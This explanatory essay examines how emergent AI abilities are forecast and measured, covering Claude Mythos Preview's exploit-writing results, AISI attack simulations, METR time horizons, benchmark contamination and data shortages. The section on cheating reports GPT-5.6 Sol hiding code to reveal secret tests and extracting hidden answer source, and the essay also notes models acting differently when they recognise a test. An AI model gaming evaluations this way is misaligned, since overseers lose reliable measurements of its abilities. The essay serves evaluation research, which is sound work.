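A hinted scaling law needs a benchmark, so somebody must first think of the ability and write problems that test it. It also needs either a correct solution to every problem or a stronger model to act as a teacher.

GSM8K came with solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the researchers had leading models write the solutions, and these were much stronger than any of the models being forecast. The researchers used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they kept only questions for which they could generate a correct solution. A company training the strongest model has no stronger model to generate solutions, so it would have to get them from people, which is feasible for school mathematics but expensive for work that takes an expert several days.

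The evidence so far is retrospective, since the large models already existed and the researchers held back their scores to test the predictions. Delphi is also the only one of the five model families trained as a scaling series on one data recipe. The main comparisons leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero on the original test, on the grounds that predicting zero is trivial. A safety team would want those cases, because they would show how often the method predicts a dangerous ability that doesn't appear.

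### Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasting became a practical matter in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave access only to selected partners, who were to use it to fix important programs.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that related training contributed. A model that learns to find and repair faults in programs practises much of what it needs to exploit them, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements produced both skills. Outsiders can't inspect the training tasks to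 see how close they came to security work.

In one Anthropic experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor, Mythos Preview, produced 181. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero, which gave forecasters no trend to extrapolate.

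In a second experiment, Anthropic gave its models partial credit. It ran them on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst fault each model could trigger from each point on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached the first level in 150 to 175 cases, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview had 595 results at the first two levels, roughly two to four times as many, and ten at the fifth. The improvement looks large at every level, but it looks like a change from nothing to something only near the top. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls the model's exploit-writing "a step-change over previous frontier models".

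### The institute's tests

Anthropic has an interest in how people see its model, so outside measurements are valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model had done in any run. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

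The ability appeared between one model and the next when measured by completed attacks, but the average number of steps completed rose by only about 40 per cent, from 16 to 22. To see how both can happen, suppose that every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. An average of 16 steps then corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6 per cent. The failure rate per step halves, and the share of complete attacks rises from 22 to 46 per cent. The real shares were zero and 30 per cent, so the steps can't all have been equally hard, but the pattern is the one Schaeffer and colleagues described for long sums.

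Results changed again in May, without a new product, when AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed the 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI, 2026). The sample is small, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs, so the ability wasn't limited to one company's model.

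The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### How fast the trend was moving

AISI also tracks a time horizon, which is how long an expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. For this measure, it uses a separate set of shorter security tasks and limits how much text a model can process on each. Growth in the time horizon gives a rough forecast of what the next models will be able to do, but AISI has had to revise its estimate of that growth.

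The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made its own estimate with ten security professionals. The table also shows the yearly growth each estimate implies.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
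| AISI, made in February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, for models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

AISI's estimate of growth over a year doubled within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI doesn't know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of steeper growth. It can no longer use its tasks to find out, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

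Someone following these trends would have expected cyber skills to improve in 2026, but by less than they did. A time horizon also averages over many tasks, so a developer can't use it to predict that a model will go from almost no working exploits to 181.

### Whether the model was ahead of the general trend

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), thought people had overreacted. Citing a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam, he pointed out that Mythos Preview is "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. He also objected to a widely shared chart of time horizons for software tasks, because it counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. He attributed much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which work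 best in fields like coding and mathematics.

His point about the index is compatible with a jump in cyber skills. An index of many tests moves little when a model improves sharply in one field, just as average loss moves little when a model learns one new skill. The index's scale also depends on its makers' modelling choices, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues, so these choices partly determine whether a model is "on trend". His objection to the 50 per cent standard is fair for the chart he was discussing, but it is weaker against AISI's trend, which requires 80 per cent.

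Users outside Anthropic had mixed experiences, which supports some of his caution. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used program curl, said the model found one minor flaw in his code and raised several false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks tested its own products with Mythos Preview and two other models and found that about 30 per cent of the reported flaws were not real, although this share fell as it gave the models more information about the code. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors who checked 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89 per cent of cases.

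### Could smaller models do the same?

If small models already had these skills, there was no new ability to predict. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Stanislav Fort tested small, cheap, openly available models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and reported that they "recovered much of the same analysis". He concluded that the advantage lies in the surrounding system and the expertise built into it, not in the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* (2026) describes his work and a second study as evidence that small models could reproduce most of the analyses that Anthropic had displayed.

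*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* replies that Fort's models had a great deal of help. He gave them the relevant pieces of code and hints about the flaw they contained, whereas Mythos Preview had started from whole programs and a general request to find a flaw. Even with this help, only one model found one of the two showpiece flaws, though most of the small models found the other. In the discussion that followed, Fort answered that AISLE's complete system had matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos Preview at finding previously unknown flaws in real software.

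Hinted scaling laws clarify this exchange. In the invented example above, a model trained with 10^20 operations gets half the problems right with the whole solution in front of it and almost none without it. Someone who tested it only with hints might conclude that it was as good as a model trained with 10^22 operations, which gets half right with only half the solution. Fort's experiment is good evidence that small models had part of the skill, and that developers who had tested earlier models with hints might have predicted it, but it isn't evidence that those models could have done the whole job unaided. His claim about AISLE's system is different, because a system that selects the right code for a model supplies some of the help itself.

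### Which kind of emergence this was

A new ability can be absent in smaller models, appear suddenly, be unpredicted or be unintended. Mythos Preview's security skills best fit the last description, if Anthropic's account of the model's training is accurate. Even then, the company was trying to improve related skills, so a gain in security work was a plausible result.

It is harder to show that the ability was absent beforehand. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, and smaller models recognised at least some of the flaws when given hints. Anthropic also has not published results for a series of models that differ only in size, which the definition by Wei and colleagues requires. The ability appeared suddenly if one counts finished exploits or complete attacks, but much less suddenly if one counts individual steps. The evidence for a sudden onset also comes largely from comparisons between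 successive products, with few measurements in between, as in the early charts for GPT-3.

The published trends got the direction right but not the size. It is unclear whether a better method would have done more. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could work for long tasks if a model started from partway through a successful attempt, but they haven't tried this on safety tests. They estimate that a single attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so a forecast based on many attempts would be expensive. The forecaster would also have had to choose exploit-writing as the ability to watch, which was easy in this case because Anthropic was already testing its earlier models for it.

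## What tests of a finished model miss and what they overstate

Forecasts of new abilities start from test scores, so mistakes in testing today's models carry over into predictions about their successors. A test can miss an ability the model has, or overstate one by giving a high score to a model that would do much worse on real work. The six difficulties that López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente list all concern missed abilities. Overstatement also matters for detection, because testers who have seen many inflated scores have reason to doubt a genuine one.

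### How the set-up changes the score

Nobody can read a model's abilities off its parameters. This opacity is the first of the six difficulties. Testers must instead judge a model by its behaviour, which depends on how they set up the test. Elicitation means using better prompts, tools, extra attempts or additional training to bring out what a model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success on a test proves a model can do at least that much, but a failure sets no upper limit, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model a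 better harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several.

Those figures are from 2024, but harnesses still make a large difference. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the standard harness from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is a fairer basis for comparing companies' models, but the higher one matters more for detecting an ability, because a determined user can also build a good harness.

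Whether a test detects an ability also depends on how the question is asked. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model, on two tasks, each in a more and a less demanding format. For analogies, the model either wrote the answer or chose between given answers. For word prediction, the researchers either asked the model what word came next or read off the probability it gave to the right word. On both tasks, the less demanding format showed the ability earlier in training. This partly answers the worry about gradual onset, because a sensitive test can detect an ability while a harder format still hides it.

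Good elicitation takes time. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first chooses and adjusts a harness on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. The token check matters for delayed appearance, another of the six difficulties, because a model that has to stop early can't show an ability that requires long work. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might pick up a missing skill from its context partway through a task, which a short test would also miss.

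Additional training can bring out abilities that prompts don't, but it requires examples. Testers can collect examples of known kinds of security flaw, for instance, but not of a kind that nobody has discovered. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### What a run of failures proves

Even with good elicitation, testers see a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model fails at a task 100 times in a row. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is

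(1 − p)^100

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds about 3 per cent of the time would still fail 100 times in a row in about one test out of 20, because (1 − 0.0295)^100 is about 0.05. The success rate that gives a 5 per cent chance of n straight failures is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Successes in a million uses at that rate |
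|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

The true rate may be zero. But to be equally confident that a model succeeds less than once in a million uses, testers would need to see about three million failures in a row.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If testers give a model ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the result on a given task never varies, the 100 attempts provide only ten independent observations. The model could then be able to do up to 26 per cent of such tasks.

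López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente also worry that observers will dismiss early successes as noise. This could easily happen on a multiple-choice test. A model that knows 4 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 28 per cent on average. On a 100-question test, a model that guesses every answer has more than a one-in-four chance of scoring at least that high. The danger is much smaller when a model can't succeed by luck. One working program that breaks into a computer is enough to establish the ability, although testers learn little from it about how reliable the ability is.

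### Abilities that nobody tests for

Repeating tests won't help find an ability that no one has thought to test for. Barnett and Thiergart count this difficulty among the limits that more thorough testing cannot overcome, and López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente also list it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's training differs so much from a person's education that experts may not think of everything the model could do. Their hypothetical example is a language model also trained on genomic data, which might identify biological threats that people had missed. The same reasoning applies to any model trained on more material than its testers know.

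Developers hope to get around the problem by testing for precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. A single improvement could produce both at once, or the dangerous ability could follow the precursor before the next test. Testers also can't choose a precursor until they know which dangerous ability they are worried about.

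Reading what a model did, rather than just its score, partly helps. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. These reviews can find behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. They also make it less of a problem that abilities can arise unintentionally, because an ability that nobody programmed can still leave visible traces.

Models might one day propose the missing tests themselves. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, but its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

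### Tests that are too easy

A test can cover the right ability but have too few hard tasks to measure it well. METR records which tasks a model completes and how long each one takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The method needs tasks both shorter and longer than this. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond them, and the estimate is an extrapolation.

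In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer. If a model completes three of those five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Repeating the same five tasks barely narrows this range, since the results tend to be the same each time.

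METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. Lee adds that the apparent acceleration of progress in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

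METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new suite that take a person about a working week, well above the old 16-hour limit. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

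Long tasks are expensive to make because METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, to find out how long the tasks take. Developers need people with similar skills to build training environments. A shortage of experts can therefore hold back both testing and training.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from one set of runs (METR, 2026). The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

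| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

The usual method counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. This may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

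METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR adds that the prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may come from the test itself.

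### Leaked questions and faulty ones

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test's questions and can solve half of the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. On new questions of similar difficulty, it would score about 50 per cent.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists other faults. Benchmark answer keys are sometimes wrong. Companies may publish only their better results. Several studies have also found that paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change scores drastically, though neither should make a difference to someone who can do the sum.

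In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so a model's total could look about right even if its results on many individual problems were wrong.

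Faulty questions do the most harm when testers need high precision. If mistakes make 2 per cent of tasks impossible, a perfect model scores 98 per cent, and testers can't use the test to show that it is 99 per cent reliable. METR gives this problem as one reason it doesn't publish a 99 per cent time horizon.

Developers can check for overlap between training tasks and test items before they train. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It searched first for identical passages and near-duplicates, then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. A check like this covers only the tasks in one round of training, so it can't establish what the underlying model had already read on the web.

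### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Even a test with no leaked or faulty questions can overstate how well a model would do at work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes. He also thinks the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. METR concedes much of the point about realism. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. The people it times are also new to the problem, so a "two-hour" task might take less time for someone who knows the project.

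Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares charts such as METR's with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than in the charts, and that the gap is widening. The typical length of tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend in METR's chart. Workplace data are also imperfect, because employees choose which tasks to give a model.

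Results from METR's new suite agree with Naam's data. The suite includes work that requires judgement, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. How much this matters depends on the ability being tested. An automatically scored test may reveal little about whether a model can manage a research group, because that work has no clear pass mark. Success at breaking into a computer is easier to define, so a tidy test may come fairly close to the real task, although it lacks defenders who fight back.

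### Training on the test task

Even if no test question has leaked, a developer may have trained its model on thousands of similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as cheating. Developers have good reasons to include instructions and question-and-answer text in pre-training, and some choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. But if one model has had more of this training than another, the difference between their scores partly reflects that.

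To measure the effect, they collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices. They fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing and C is the compute used for pre-training. The constant c is the point where scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same compute.

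Newer models led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

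They also tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They trained copies of these models on the practice questions and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead. When both groups then received the full practice, the difference disappeared again.

The most convincing evidence that practice with the format matters comes from changing the questions instead of the models. In a cloze test, the researcher checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation, without listing the options in the prompt. ARC (a set of school questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3) and HellaSwag normally use this format, while MMLU lists the options. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

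| Benchmark | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in each format, so leaked questions can't easily explain why the gap appeared only with multiple choice. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to the cloze format cut the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. For the same compute, newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions on these benchmarks, but no better on the knowledge being tested.

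### What equal practice does to emergence

The same correction changes the model size at which an ability seems to appear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested only the older models on MMLU at several points during the additional training and recorded the size at which scores began to rise above guessing.

| Practice examples | Pre-training compute at which scores rise |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
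| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to the scale of one with 410 million. The scores also became easier to predict. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63 per cent of the variation before the practice and 95 per cent after it.

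This explanation differs from the metric critique because the researchers kept the same metric. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU, as Du and colleagues also found. But the explanation suggests another reading of Du and colleagues' threshold at a loss of about 2.2. Part of what their models lacked above that loss may have been the skill of answering multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues' small Qwen models, some of which never learned the answer format, fit this reading.

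One objection is that the additional training taught the ability instead of revealing it. This objection is strong for GSM8K, since 200 million tokens of mathematics examples probably teach some mathematics. It is weaker for MMLU, because the practice material came from other tests and had only about 30 million tokens, which is little for learning 57 subjects. Scores also rose more smoothly with compute in the cloze format, which involves no additional training. The distinction may not matter much to a safety team, because if a few thousand examples are enough to produce a dangerous ability, someone with access to the model's parameters could train it on them.

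### Where the data problem meets the measurement problem

Developers who run short of human text often rewrite what they have to resemble a test, as Niklaus and colleagues did with web pages. Equal practice removed leads of 7 and 19 points in the comparison above, so a rise of a few points after adding such text is weak evidence that it made up for missing human data. To separate real gains from practice with the format, researchers would have to give the models equal practice before comparing them, or also measure the change in a format that the synthetic text doesn't resemble.

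The correction requires task-relevant examples, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks. They see no problem if developers lack the examples too, because then no model has had an unfair amount of practice. But if a company has private examples that outside testers can't obtain, such as recordings of experts at work, the testers can't give rival models the same practice or tell how much of its model's score comes from that practice.

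Gaps in coverage also limit testing. If a hospital has records of only 40 patients with a rare disease, a developer who trains on all of them has none left for a test. If the developer keeps them all for testing and the model fails on every one, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Any records used for elicitation leave fewer for training and testing.

### How late a warning may come

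*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the problem of missed abilities as one of delay. The model places dangerous abilities on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and AI systems move up one level per period. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity r, the rate at which tests there detect an ability that is present. Testers estimate the danger as the highest level with a positive test result.

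Suppose a government wants to know when a system passes level 5. If the system has reached level y, the chance that no test has yet registered the crossing is

e^(−S)

where S is the sensitivity added up over all levels from 5 to y. With r = 0.5 throughout, S at the top of the scale is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance of missing the crossing is 8 per cent. Now suppose that testers run out of money for harder tests, so that r drops to 0.1 above level 6. Then S is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to 41 per cent.

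The table adds a better-funded programme with r = 2. These rates reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report.

| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if someone notices |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| r = 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| r = 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| r = 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 periods |

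With r = 0.5, cutting the harder tests slightly shortens the average delay, from 1.5 periods to 1.3, because the average leaves out crossings that nobody notices and there are fewer late discoveries without the harder tests. An agency that judged its tests by how quickly they had raised past alarms could therefore think the tests had improved. If the threshold lies above the level at which testing drops off, the chance of a miss exceeds 80 per cent in both programmes.

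In this model, gradual onset helps the testers as long as they have enough tests, because a system whose level rises slowly encounters many of them before it reaches the threshold. If sensitivity is constant, the estimate soon trails the true level by about 1/r, which is half a level at r = 2 and two levels at r = 0.5. Placing all the tests above the threshold would eventually catch most crossings but give almost no warning beforehand.

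The percentages are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say real sensitivities are hard to estimate. Their model also puts all dangers on one scale and excludes false alarms. False alarms matter in practice because developers under a tight deadline may dismiss a true warning as a false alarm, which Bova and colleagues list as a barrier. If an ability has no test, sensitivity is zero and the chance of missing the ability is 100 per cent at every level. For abilities that testers can name, Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of AI systems and tests of more severe dangers.

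## Whether the two obstacles would delay transformative AI

A shortage of data or a missed ability delays transformative AI only if it slows developers in building a capable system, slows people in recognising what it can do, or slows businesses and public bodies in using it widely enough to change the economy. For example, a company without enough patient records may be unable to build a good diagnostic model. A company that has built one may not know how good it is because its tests are poor. A model known to be good may go unused because doctors or regulators don't trust it.

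López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente don't separate the three. Their argument about data is mainly about building, and their argument about new abilities is about recognition, so neither implies a delay without a further step.

### Data shortages in an intelligence explosion

In a September 2026 essay, Forethought argued that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. Forethought considered an explosion driven by better software, while computing power grows only slowly.

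Before that can start, developers have to build a system that matches people at AI research, and Forethought concedes the most about this phase. Shortages of text, and of good text, already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. There is plenty of program code but little data that demonstrates research judgement. Forethought accepts that collecting the missing data could cause a significant delay if skills keep transferring poorly between tasks, but it discusses this phase only briefly.

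In Forethought's account, the explosion begins roughly when a company's AIs alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. From then on, Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and forecasts of an explosion extrapolate that progress. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

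It does predict slower progress once training data reach the best level that human experts can supply. It also predicts what it calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. When AI models invent a replacement, no such body of text will exist, so they may understand their own invention less well than they understand the transformer. Adding a write-up of the invention to the next model's training data would help only a little, because models need many varied examples. Models could write those examples, but that would take time and compute.

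Forethought argues that neither obstacle prevents acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same factor. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The table shows how different kinds of data problem would change these times, in months.

| Effect of data problems | First step | Second step | Third step | All steps together |
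|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 36 |
| The handicap grows by half at each step | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 48 |
| The handicap doubles at each step | 12 | 12 | 12 | No limit |

If data problems make every step take 50 per cent longer, each step is still half as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. But if the slowdown factor doubles at each step, there is no acceleration. The argument for a constant factor is that every new technique arrives without a body of human writing about it, so no technique is at a greater disadvantage than the one before. Nobody has measured this. The factor might grow if later techniques are further from anything people have written about, or shrink if models learn to manage with fewer examples.

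The essay also describes a problem that could prevent the explosion. Some improvements to algorithms work better when developers train models with more compute and more data. If holding training compute constant would halve the pace of software progress, it would also halve the parameter that determines whether progress accelerates. Forethought classes this as a compute bottleneck because it would arise however much data there was. That is reasonable, but the essay's optimism about data is therefore not a forecast of an explosion.

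After an intelligence explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of jobs not covered in its training. Forethought expects that by then it will need about as many examples as a person does, or fewer. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning algorithm, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. A learning method developed on digital tasks might therefore work in a warehouse even if a model trained on those tasks does not.

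The data would have to come from workplaces. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience. Many companies would refuse, because their data distinguish them from competitors. Forethought expects exclusive deals to overcome much of this resistance and competition to wear down the rest. In an exclusive deal, a company's data would train a model that works only for that company. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

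### Reasons to expect years of delay

Before the essay appeared, Transformer had reported the case for a longer delay. Tom Reed thinks the lack of data will hold up AI research, because running huge computing clusters or coordinating dozens of lines of research takes experience that nobody has recorded. Even a more efficient learner can't learn from records that don't exist. Collecting this data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would need time to work out how to use the new kind of data. Reed expects such delays to add up to several years. He also thinks an automated researcher would be particularly bad at inventing new paradigms, which is one of the ways Forethought expects AI to become a more efficient learner.

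If models will need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field, as Dwarkesh Patel believes, their use would be delayed even if AI research sped up. The sceptics say synthetic data may not help, because a model that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't generate realistic examples of one.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a precedent. According to Transformer's summary of their case study, developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but the work took decades rather than hours because safe testing was slow. Insiders repeatedly failed to foresee the delay. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, cites a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving made since 1960, in which all 27 predictions whose deadlines had passed were wrong.

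This is good evidence that success in simulation can precede success on the road by many years. It is weaker evidence that a lack of data caused the delay, because regulation and the very high reliability that people demand of a car may have caused part of it. A better learning algorithm than those developers had would also need fewer trials.

But faster learning doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed to prove that a car is safe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes a fatal crash less than once in 100 million miles, its developer needs about 300 million miles of driving without one. Simulation can replace some of those miles only if the developer has shown that the simulator is accurate. In work where rare mistakes do serious harm, a shortage of real data can therefore delay the use of a system even after it has stopped slowing the system's learning.

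### How much real-world data a learner needs

The question underlying these disagreements is how much real-world data an AI system needs to learn a job. Transformer says that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed. Optimists take this as proof that much more efficient learning is possible. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because a teenager has already spent some 16 years learning to see, move and predict what others will do. A pre-trained model also brings earlier learning to a new job, though much less of it concerns the physical world.

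The table shows how long it would take to record enough experience for one job.

| Experience the learner needs | With 1,000 people recording | With 100,000 people recording |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | About 4 months | About a day |
| 30,000 years | 30 years | About 4 months |
| 3 million years | 3,000 years | 30 years |

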